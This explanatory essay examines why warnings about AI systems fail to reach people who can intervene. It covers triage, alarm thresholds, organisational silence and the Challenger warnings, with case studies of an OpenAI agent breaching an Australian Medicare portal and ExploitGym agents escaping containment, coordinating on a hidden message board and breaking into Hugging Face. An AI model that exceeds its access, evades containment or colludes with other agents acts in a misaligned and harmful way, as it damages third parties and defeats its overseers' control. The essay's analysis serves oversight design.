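# Risk-routing failures in human oversight: why warnings do not reach people who can intervene in time

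## What it takes for a warning to lead to action

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system to reduce its risks, and intervene when they need to. Lawmakers and companies rely on it to guard against errors that engineers have not managed to remove, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight can fail because people do not spot the system's errors, which is what debate tends to focus on. It can also fail after a person or a monitoring tool has spotted the danger, because the warning often does not reach someone who can use it.

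In the early hours of 19 June 2026, for example, an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. It was running inside OpenAI, the American company that built it, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data out of one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models' performance.

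The government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what happened next, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, four weeks later, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address that takes security tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours, until the cybersecurity staff did their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability after the weekend, on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

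The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reviewed the affair in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which calls the timeliness and method of the first disclosure inadequate. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

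The September email came too late to prevent the June break-in, but it could still prevent a second intruder from using the same security hole, which was open for nearly three months. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, so the known damage was small. The warning's route would have been just as slow if the damage had been large.

### A name for the problem

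A *risk-routing failure* occurs when a warning exists but does not reach, in time, a person who is able and authorised to act on it. This is a descriptive phrase; oversight researchers have no common name for the problem, though they have named related ones. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes "fictional human oversight", where an organisation keeps its reviewers but they lack the time, evidence or authority to do the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control. Both phrases describe a person who has the oversight role but can do little in it. A risk-routing failure may involve such a person, or a competent one whom nobody warned.

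A "warning" here is any sign of danger that a person or a monitoring tool has noticed, such as an automatic alert or an employee's email. A log that nobody has examined does not count. So, according to the published timeline, the weeks between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's discovery of it were a failure of detection, and the routing failure began only when OpenAI discovered the breach. Better detectors would have shortened the earlier delay but would not have changed the four weeks or the public inbox.

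Definitions of oversight vary. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define it as supervision of a system by one or more people, usually with the authority to change how the system runs or what effects it has. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight is deliberate, so an organisation must assign people to it and train them, though it can be spread over several people, ranks or organisations. An engineer who happens to notice something odd and writes to her manager is not exercising oversight by that definition. Her email is still a warning, and an organisation that has planned only for its appointed overseers may have no process for handling it.

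### The five steps

Five things must happen before a warning can prevent harm. A person must notice it. Someone must judge it serious during *triage*, the first assessment of how serious a warning is and who should see it. Someone must pass it on to a person with more authority (*escalation*). It must reach a person with the *authority to intervene*, the recognised right to pause, stop or change the system without first asking anybody else. That person must then act, which requires an *override mechanism*, the technical means of pausing, stopping or reversing what the system does. All five must happen within the *decision window*, the time between the first warning and the moment when intervention no longer prevents the harm.

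Sometimes one person takes all the steps in a second, and the warning doesn't need to be routed to anyone else. Sterz and colleagues imagine somebody overseeing a factory robot who sees that it is about to injure a worker and presses the stop button. Routing becomes necessary when the steps are split up, as when a tool raises the alert, an analyst reads it, a manager decides whether it is serious enough to interrupt an executive's evening, and the executive has to ask an engineer which switch to use.

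In the Medicare case, problems arose at more than one step. OpenAI was slow to pass the warning on and sent it to a poorly chosen address. Triage on the Australian side was also harder than it looked. PM&C found that the government had well-tested processes for malicious cyber activity, but that these were not built to recognise a novel incident. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. The email was about a vulnerability in a server, and a security team treated it as a routine server vulnerability. It took longer for word to spread of the more important fact that an AI agent had found and used the vulnerability on its own.

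### "They were warned"

People say this after most disasters, and it can mean three quite different things.

When a warning does not lead to action, it may never have reached anyone who could intervene, because it sat in a queue, a supervisor thought it trivial, or it went to a committee with no power over the system. It may have reached the decision-maker too late for them to change anything, even if they fully agreed with it. Or someone with the authority to intervene may have received it in time, considered it, and decided to carry on.

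The routing worked only in the last case. An overruled warning is therefore not a risk-routing failure under the definition above, even if the outcome was bad. The decision to overrule it may have been reckless, but it may also have been reasonable, because anyone who runs a large system hears more warnings than they can act on. Most of those warnings come to nothing, though after an accident everyone remembers the one that was right.

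The outcomes are easy to confuse because in each case the sender sees only that she raised the alarm and the system kept running. If a middle manager reads her email and dismisses it, she feels overruled. But if the manager had no authority to decide whether the system should run, her warning never reached the person who did. When a warning arrives too late, the minutes of a meeting may record that the executives "accepted the risk" even though they no longer had a decision to make. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to establish who had the authority, what that person knew, and when they knew it.

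The remedy also depends on where the warning fails, since a faster channel won't change a director who hears every warning and dismisses it, and warnings that stop with lower-level staff won't reach a new director either.

### What the person at the end of the route needs

Sterz and colleagues, a group from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk. From this, they derived four conditions a person must meet to achieve that purpose reliably.

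*Causal power is* the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. What is sufficient depends on the setting. Somebody working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem. A person who can only observe lacks causal power, as does one who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or acting in a workplace that by default disregards what the overseer does. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, which is costly.

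*Epistemic access* means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about one's decision situation. The overseer has to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do.

*Self-control* means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone who is badly short of sleep, or whose job is too dull for a normal person to concentrate on, may be unable to do this. *Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk. If a company also asks a recruiter to monitor its hiring tool for unfairness, her two jobs may conflict.

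On this account, moral responsibility consists of the first three conditions together, which gives the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental support for a link between having a choice and feeling responsible. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. The study measured how people perceived their own part in the crash, so it doesn't show who would have prevented it. But it suggests that an overseer without real options may also come to feel that she knows less.

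For the routing of warnings, causal power and epistemic access matter most, and the same person must have both. In a large organisation they are usually split at first, for example between an analyst who sees from the alerts that something is wrong but cannot stop it and an executive who could stop it but does not know about it. Neither is an effective overseer by the standard of Sterz and colleagues. Routing a warning means bringing the two conditions together in one person before the decision window closes, either by carrying the knowledge to the person with power or by giving power to the person who knows. Time pressure can undermine both conditions. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person with seconds to react may not grasp the situation, and may miss the button altogether if the override is available only for a moment.

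They acknowledge that their account is conceptual, leaves "sufficient" deliberately vague, and, for simplicity, does not cover the responsibility of groups. It describes the person who receives a warning but includes little about how the warning reaches them.

### Able to act, and something worth doing

Gaube and colleagues go further, treating oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, also divides overseers into layers. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects a single faulty report from an AI tool that reads scans. If the tool keeps making the same mistake, somebody has to retrain it or suspend its use, which a radiologist cannot do alone. She reports the pattern to another layer, such as the developers or the clinical lead.

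Monitoring, in this framework, requires that the relevant cues be available and that the overseer detect them and interpret them correctly. Cues that arrive late or are scattered across several systems undermine monitoring regardless of the overseer's skill.

For intervention, Gaube and colleagues separate the *capability* of the overseer from the *feasibility* of the intervention. Capability includes the overseer's permissions, skill, willingness, grasp of the situation and coordination with colleagues. Feasibility depends on whether the action is available at that moment, whether it addresses the risk, how much effort and money it requires, and what new dangers it creates. If the radiologist has every permission and is certain that the tool is misreading scans, but the only switch turns off all imaging in a hospital with a full emergency department, she is capable but the intervention is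 barely feasible. If the tool had its own switch but she were forbidden to use it, the intervention would be feasible but she would lack the capability. More training would not solve either problem, because the first requires a separate switch and the second requires permission.

The line between capability and feasibility is not perfectly sharp. Permissions count towards capability and "governing policies and processes" towards feasibility, so a rule that only a committee may suspend the tool could fall under either. There is no evidence yet that hospitals or companies that use the framework have fewer accidents. Gaube and colleagues tested it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it was workable and revealed gaps.

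Three organisational causes of failure follow from this. An organisation may have no *override mechanism*, so nobody who receives the warning has causal power, because no intervention is feasible. It may have left *authority* unclear, so the means exist but nobody is sure of being allowed to use them. In that case, people lack causal power because they lack capability. Or the person with the means and the authority may have no *access to information*, and so lack epistemic access.

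Real failures rarely have a single cause. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, restates the conditions of Sterz and colleagues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and collects examples. The clearest example of missing authority is from 2020, when England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades and its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Several causes combined in Poland's job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the formal right to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, the outputs were hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Their right to override was therefore close to a pseudo-option. The EDPS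 lists the case under override mechanisms, but the fault lay at least as much with authority and information.

Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, Robodebt, falls outside all three causes because the problem was the staff's intentions. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had both the power and the understanding to stop wrongful debt notices, but management's targets rewarded them for volume.

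### An invented example

In this invented example, an AI company uses a coding agent on its own software. A monitoring tool detects that the agent has weakened a security check and raises an alert. An automatic update will carry the change into customers' systems in 36 hours. Pausing the agent after that will not help, so the decision window is 36 hours.

| Step | What has to happen | Chance of success | Delay |
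|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | An analyst opens the alert | 90% | 2 hours |
| Judged serious | She works out what the change does | 90% | 6 hours |
| Passed on | Her team leader raises it at the next daily meeting | 90% | 24 hours |
| Received | The head of infrastructure, who may pause the agent, reads the note | 90% | 12 hours |
| Acted on | She pauses the agent and blocks the update | 90% | 1 hour |
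| Whole route | | 59% | 45 hours |

Each 90% is the chance that a step succeeds if the one before it did, so the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The five steps together therefore lose about four warnings in ten. Perfecting one step, say by ensuring that an analyst opens every alert, raises that chance only to 66%. To deliver nine warnings in ten, every step would have to work about 98% of the time.

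Adding a second route helps more. If the company adds another chain of five steps, equally reliable and fully independent of the first, a warning is lost only when both chains fail. The probability of that is 0.41 × 0.41, or about 17%, so about 83% of warnings get through. But full independence is rare. If both chains end with the same head of infrastructure and the same pause button, they share two steps, and only 75% of warnings get through. If both also depend on the same analyst opening the same alert, 70% do. A second route can also make the first less reliable. In their hiring case, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two appointed overseers, since each could leave the matter to the other.

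None of this accounts for delays. Even if the company is lucky and every step succeeds, the delays add up to 45 hours, and the warning arrives nine hours after the window closes. More than half of that time is spent waiting for a meeting. Nobody is careless, and checking each step on its own would reveal no fault.

The company could hold the meeting sooner. It could also make some decisions before the system is in use, with the help of risk-management standards such as ISO 31000. Or it could let the analyst pause the agent herself. That would remove two steps, raise the chance of success to 73%, and stop the agent after nine hours instead of 45. But she would also pause it on some nights when nothing was wrong, and she knows less than the head of infrastructure about what a pause would disrupt. The company would have to accept that.

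## How an alarm is judged when it first comes in

An analyst who is authorized to pause an agent herself still has to decide whether an alert justifies a pause. She makes this decision, called triage, in minutes and from partial information.

### What the analyst works with

OpenAI runs a monitor over the coding agents its staff use. According to LLMBase, the monitor reviews each conversation within 30 minutes of its end. It covers the commands the agent ran, the results, and the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons through a task. It categorises the behaviour and assigns a severity level. When something looks anomalous, people from OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams investigate.

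An alert already has a label when a person first sees it, and the label affects how they respond. A security specialist who receives a "server compromise" will look for the vulnerability and fix it, while a researcher who receives the same event as "unexpected model behaviour" will ask why the agent broke in.

The severity scale matters as much. The news site AINews reports that OpenAI reserves its highest level for rare, high-stakes cases such as "coherent scheming", meaning roughly that an agent consistently pursues a hidden aim. To apply that level, an analyst has to judge what the agent was trying to do, which is hard even with the transcript. It is much easier to determine whether the agent connected to a machine it had no permission to use, and the analyst may be able to check that in a log.

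The person reviewing an alarm may not have the transcript. A network monitoring tool records which machine contacted which, but not the reasoning behind it, while someone reading the reasoning may not see the network traffic. A reviewer with only one of these records can find the event puzzling but not alarming.

If the person judging an alarm remains unsure and no rule says what to do next, the system keeps running, because that requires nobody to act. Putting off the decision until tomorrow has the same effect as dismissing the alarm until then. A company can reverse this default by requiring a pause unless somebody shows that the alarm is harmless, but it will then pause a good deal of harmless work, with the amount depending on the number of false alarms.

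### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs a day, 5 of which are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day it raises 4.5 correct alarms (0.9 × 5) and about 100 false ones (0.01 × 9,995), so about 4% of the alarms are real. At 15 minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 26 hours, more than three people can do in an eight-hour day.

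Most alarms are false because dangerous runs are rare. If 500 of the 10,000 runs were dangerous, 83% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Even when only 4% are real, an alarm is informative because it raises the chance that a run is dangerous from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 23.

The company can adjust the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. The figures below for the other two settings are also invented, but any monitor involves this kind of trade-off.

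| Threshold | Dangerous runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Hours of work | Dangerous runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 13 | 23% | 3 | 2 a day |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 104 | 4% | 26 | 1 every 2 days |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 505 | 1% | 126 | 1 every 10 days |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 15 hours of work for each additional dangerous run caught, and lowering it from middle to low adds about 250 hours for each.

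These figures assume that somebody examines every alarm. One analyst working eight hours can examine 32. At the middle threshold, she opens fewer than a third of the alarms and finds 1.4 real ones on an average day. At the high threshold, she opens all 13 and finds 3. Unless the company hires more people or ranks the alarms well, she will find fewer dangerous runs if the monitor is made more sensitive.

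At the middle threshold, an analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 96% of the time and might not learn of her mistakes for weeks. Under these conditions, analysts tend to develop a habit of dismissing alarms, called *alarm fatigue*. In the earlier five-step example, if fatigue lowered the success rate of the analyst's step from 90% to 60% and the other steps stayed the same, the share of warnings that get through would fall from 59% to 39%.

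Pausing on every alarm would produce about 22 needless pauses for each useful one at the middle threshold. That is still worthwhile if an unstopped dangerous run does more than 22 times as much harm as a needless pause. Pausing an agent that allocates a hospital's beds may do a lot of harm, while pausing a test that no customer depends on usually causes only a delay.

OpenAI's monitor for coding agents is strict about what it flags. AINews reports that in about five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level. That left people about seven alerts a day to review, and OpenAI's own testers had deliberately provoked many of them. The workload is light, but the number of dangerous runs missed is unknown. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, though this check covers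 only what employees happened to notice.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without free access to the internet. Instead they found each other, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

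METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, so what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI, mainly from its technical report of August 2026, which gives the times of many events to the minute.

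The message board began on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared software store asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet in a way OpenAI had not intended. Around that time an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI does not identify the team or anyone the team told.

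On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open network services, inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI later found that agents had already gained administrator access to the store on 26 June. They kept it for more than a week, and late on 4 July their activity overloaded the store and took it down. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders discovered an administrator-level compromise. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, and had a rebuilt store running early on 6 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI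 says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Security testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

The leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although the team in May had seen the board and responders had described it on 27 June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the board's clearing as a side effect of rebuilding the store, though Axios's wording, that OpenAI "cleared the message board", suggests a deliberate remedy. The agents had a new board by that afternoon, 8 July.

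The first confirmed leak of internal data from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the intrusion continued until 13 July. No alarm went off at OpenAI, which had monitors that read chains of thought but was not running them on these evaluations.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a cyberattack that *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes as unusually automated. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

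At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the software store's credentials. Nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine underlying the test environment and created another administrator account. The response time was respectable for a human team, but the agents had reached the secrets within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert.

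The connection emerged on 20 July through a routine request from OpenAI, which had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software store during its own investigation.

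OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. By the 23rd it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on the 25th it stopped all training and use of the main model. It then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on the 29th, ten days after the alert.

The delays look like this if one counts from each warning to the leak of 11 July and to the halt that began on 19 July:

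| Warning | Who had it | Leak at Hugging Face | Testing halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May: message board and internet access | An internal team | 46 days later | 54 days later |
| 27 June: port sweep | On-call responders | 14 days later | 22 days later |
| 5 July: outage and compromise | Responders and their leaders | 6 days later | 14 days later |
| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | The public, including OpenAI | 5 days earlier | 3 days later |
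| 19 July: credential activity | Responders | 8 days earlier | 5½ hours later |

The halt of 5 to 7 July does not count here, because testing resumed after it. Months earlier, two employees had also emailed executives more general warnings about poor monitoring during tests, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

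### Would anyone have seen it at the time?

On the day OpenAI's technical report came out, Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI put it more softly in the report, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, OpenAI wrote "should have" instead of "could have". That is a stronger admission, since almost any signal could have led somebody to act.

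Hindsight bias is a good reason to distrust a table like the one above. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had supposedly ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They were largely unaware that knowing the ending had affected their answers. Anyone who already knows about Hugging Face when reading about the port sweep of 27 June is in the same position.

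Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) argues that American officials had many signals of a Japanese attack in 1941, but that these were mixed with many others that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. She called the useless signals noise, and it was easy to tell them from the relevant ones only after the attack.

Noise must have been a serious problem at OpenAI. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour during an ExploitGym run may mean only that the test is working. OpenAI's chronology lists the alarms that mattered but does not include the number of others that its on-call staff handled in those weeks. The decision of 27 June looks careless if they handled three others, but is easier to understand if they handled three hundred.

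But noise explains why people fail to recognise a signal, and on 27 June the responders did recognise it. They had investigated the alert, found its source and worked out that agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network. They still had to judge whether this was serious enough to stop a test, and that judgement depends little on hindsight. Whatever happened in July, staff knew that afternoon that models with reduced safeguards, chosen for a test of their hacking ability, had got around the separation that was supposed to contain them. Stopping would have delayed an internal evaluation, and what staff knew that day was enough to justify the delay.

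The activity was inside the research environment, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the staff knew agents had reached the internet a month before. If they didn't know, they may have believed that this was a messy test with no route to the outside. That makes their decision more understandable, but it was still a poor one, because they had just learned that one of the barriers had failed and had no particular reason to trust the others.

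The verdict for late May is milder. Agents that OpenAI had cut off from the internet were using it, which is a fault whatever they were doing there. Seeing this justified an urgent report to whoever was responsible for containment, and holding back the affected runs until somebody had closed the route. Halting all testing is harder to defend given what was known that day, since an agent asking for a missing file looks more like a nuisance than an attack. The technical report also describes agents using strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May. That makes the whole month look worse in hindsight, but there is no indication that anybody at OpenAI knew of it then, so it can't count against the team.

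OpenAI stopped the tests on 5 July, but it made a mistake by restarting them two days later. By 6 July it knew that agents had found a previously unknown flaw in commercial software and used it to make themselves administrators, because it reported the flaw to the software's developer that day. A model that has found one such flaw may find another, and fixing the first does not change what the model is inclined to do. That alone was reason to keep the tests paused until somebody could explain why the agents behaved as they did, as well as how they got in. The restart looked safer than it was because OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board. OpenAI has since said in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the July intrusion "primarily as a security issue". The 5 July repair and the Australian handling of the Medicare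 email fit the same pattern.

Hindsight is most misleading when judging the response to the disclosure of 16 July. Hugging Face had described an attack by AI agents without saying whose they were, so OpenAI was one of many possible sources when it asked Hugging Face whether it should be worried. The disclosure did not justify a stop by itself, but it did justify a search of OpenAI's own logs, given that its agents had broken into a server less than two weeks before. The search would have taken little effort.

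It is clearer that stopping the run on 27 June was justified than that it would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that carried out the attack came from runs launched after 7 July and used new routes they found after the rebuild. Ending one run in June would have achieved little by itself. It would have helped if, in the two weeks available, staff had also examined the software store, where agents had held administrator access since 26 June, and someone had combined their findings with those from May.

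It is also unclear whether 27 June was a risk-routing failure in the strict sense. If the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run, a warning reached the right people in time and they decided against stopping it. OpenAI writes that they "advised", which leaves open whether anyone above them made the decision or was even asked.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's reforms deal with triage more directly than with any other step. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tool access that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page people at any hour who are authorized to end the experiment.

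The largest change is that OpenAI expects staff who receive such a page to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to pause the run if the alert counted as severe. They could not have called it a false positive, because their investigation had confirmed the activity. The decision would therefore have depended on severity, and OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, with a set response for each level. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. Both were present on 27 June, and an analyst can check for them without deciding whether the agent was scheming.

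The list is part of a new protocol within OpenAI's existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol deals with misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developers did not intend. It covers alerts from monitoring tools and reports from employees, so an observation like the one in late May would have a reporting route. It is also meant to specify which teams must join a response, so that a security team does not handle a strange pattern of agent behaviour alone. It is to state who decides on pauses, containment and notifying outsiders as well.

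OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but for its retrospective reviews OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. A monitor adjusted to find a known event will probably do better on that event than on the next one. The claim also doesn't establish that the team would have acted on the page. In June a tool alerted people two weeks ahead, and they let the run continue.

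The 30-minute rule can also force an analyst to pause runs she has not examined, and how often this happens depends on the threshold for paging her. If she needs 15 minutes for each alarm, she can clear two in half an hour, so when three arrive together she has to pause one run without examining it. This hardly matters at a few pages a week, but at the hypothetical monitor's 104 alarms a day it would happen constantly. Researchers whose work kept stopping would press for a higher threshold, which would cause some warnings to be missed again. OpenAI announced the rule without figures on how often it leads to a pause.

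Under the protocol, someone will also have to approve restoring a system after an incident. In July, that person would have decided whether testing could resume on the 7th. OpenAI has not said what the approver must know before deciding. In July the store was working again and the known hole was closed, so an approver who asked only about those two things would have let testing resume.

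## Why people keep silent and why superiors do not listen

People who approve restarting a system depend on what their colleagues have told them. OpenAI's leaders restarted testing in July 2026 without knowing about the agents' message board. There is no sign that anyone hid it. But in most organisations bad news weakens on its way up, partly because people soften it or keep it to themselves and partly because superiors discount what they hear.

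### Keeping quiet

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the *MUM effect* in 1970, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, a student learned that another participant should phone home for either good or bad news, and had the chance to tell him. Students who knew the news was good tended to say so, while those who knew it was bad were more likely to mention only that there had been a call. The messenger had done nothing wrong in either case, so fear of blame can't be the whole explanation.

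Charles Bond and Evan Anderson (1987) studied why people are reluctant to give bad news by having participants tell someone how he had done on a test. Participants took about twice as long to report a failure as a success when the recipient could see them, but the delay disappeared when he could not. The discomfort seems to come mostly from being seen delivering the news, which is an argument for letting people report anonymously.

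Reporting bad news is often riskier at work. Keil, Im and Mähring (2007) note in *Reporting bad news on software projects* that people who report trouble often lose face, and that personal risk makes them more reluctant to speak up. As a result, according to *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, senior managers may not learn for weeks, months or even years that a large project has gone wrong.

People also keep quiet when others around them stay calm. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported it. Of 10 who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, one did. When three ordinary students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, although about 98% of such groups should contain at least one person who would have reported it alone (1 − 0.25³). Many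 of those who did not report the smoke had decided that it was steam or something else harmless. Analysts are in a similar position when an alert appears in a shared chat channel and everyone can see that nobody else has reacted.

Rank makes speaking up harder still. In a 1966 hospital study by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a doctor the nurses had never met phoned the ward and ordered 20 mg of an unfamiliar drug. The label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. An observer had to stop 21 of the 22 nurses from giving it, and about half of those 21 had noticed the limit. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study with Valium, which nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 complied. It is hard to say whether knowing the drug or talking to colleagues made the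 difference, but most people evidently can object to a superior under the right conditions.

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that employees throughout an organisation can become silent about problems. Managers who dislike criticism, or who assume that staff are self-interested and that management knows best, tend to centralise decisions and create few ways to report upwards. Employees talk to one another, conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and stop doing it. Managers hear no complaints and assume that employees agree. The first experiment to test this model, *Organizational Silence and Whistle-Blowing on IT Projects*, used role-playing to examine how company policies, managers' habits and demographic differences between staff and top managers produce a climate of silence.

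A warning can also weaken without anyone suppressing it. Suppose an engineer rates a danger 10 out of 10, each of three managers above her lowers the rating by a fifth before passing it on, and the executive at the top stops a system only if the rating is at least 6. The executive receives a rating of 10 × 0.8³, or about 5, and lets the system run. With only two managers in between, the rating would have been 6.4 and the executive would have stopped the system.

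### The deaf effect

A superior may fail to act even on a warning that nobody has softened. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey called this the *deaf effect* in a 2001 study of auditors who had reported problems in software projects to organisations that then did not act. *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) defines it as managers' failure to hear, respond to or accept such reports and change course.

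Cuellar tested what makes managers ignore warnings by asking 105 undergraduates to act as a project leader who has just received a report of serious problems while management is pressing for the system to go live. They could launch the system or hold it for further testing. He varied the reporter's credibility and whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job. Participants who considered the report relevant were willing to hold the system back. How relevant they considered it depended on the reporter's credibility and role, and on how risky they thought the launch was.

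Similar experiments show that the messenger matters. Participants in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014) ignored people who lacked credibility or whose job did not include reporting bad news. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, found that even the reporter's gender affected how relevant the message seemed. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009) adds the recipient's illusion of control and a highly political workplace to the reasons bad news is ignored.

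Nobody's bonus or career is at stake in role-playing, so these studies are better evidence of which reports people dismiss than of how often real managers dismiss them. The effect of the reporter's role is still a problem for AI companies, because the person who notices an agent behaving strangely is often a researcher working on something else. Superiors are more likely to ignore her than an appointed monitor with the same facts.

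### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, also reconstructed the warnings hour by hour.

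The warnings had begun in 1977, when a test showed that the booster joint opened slightly at ignition, although the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. He wrote two further memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission found no reply to them. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, apparently never received copies.

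By 1986, people at four levels had to certify that a shuttle was ready. Contractors such as Thiokol were at Level IV, and project managers at Marshall were at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was at Level I.

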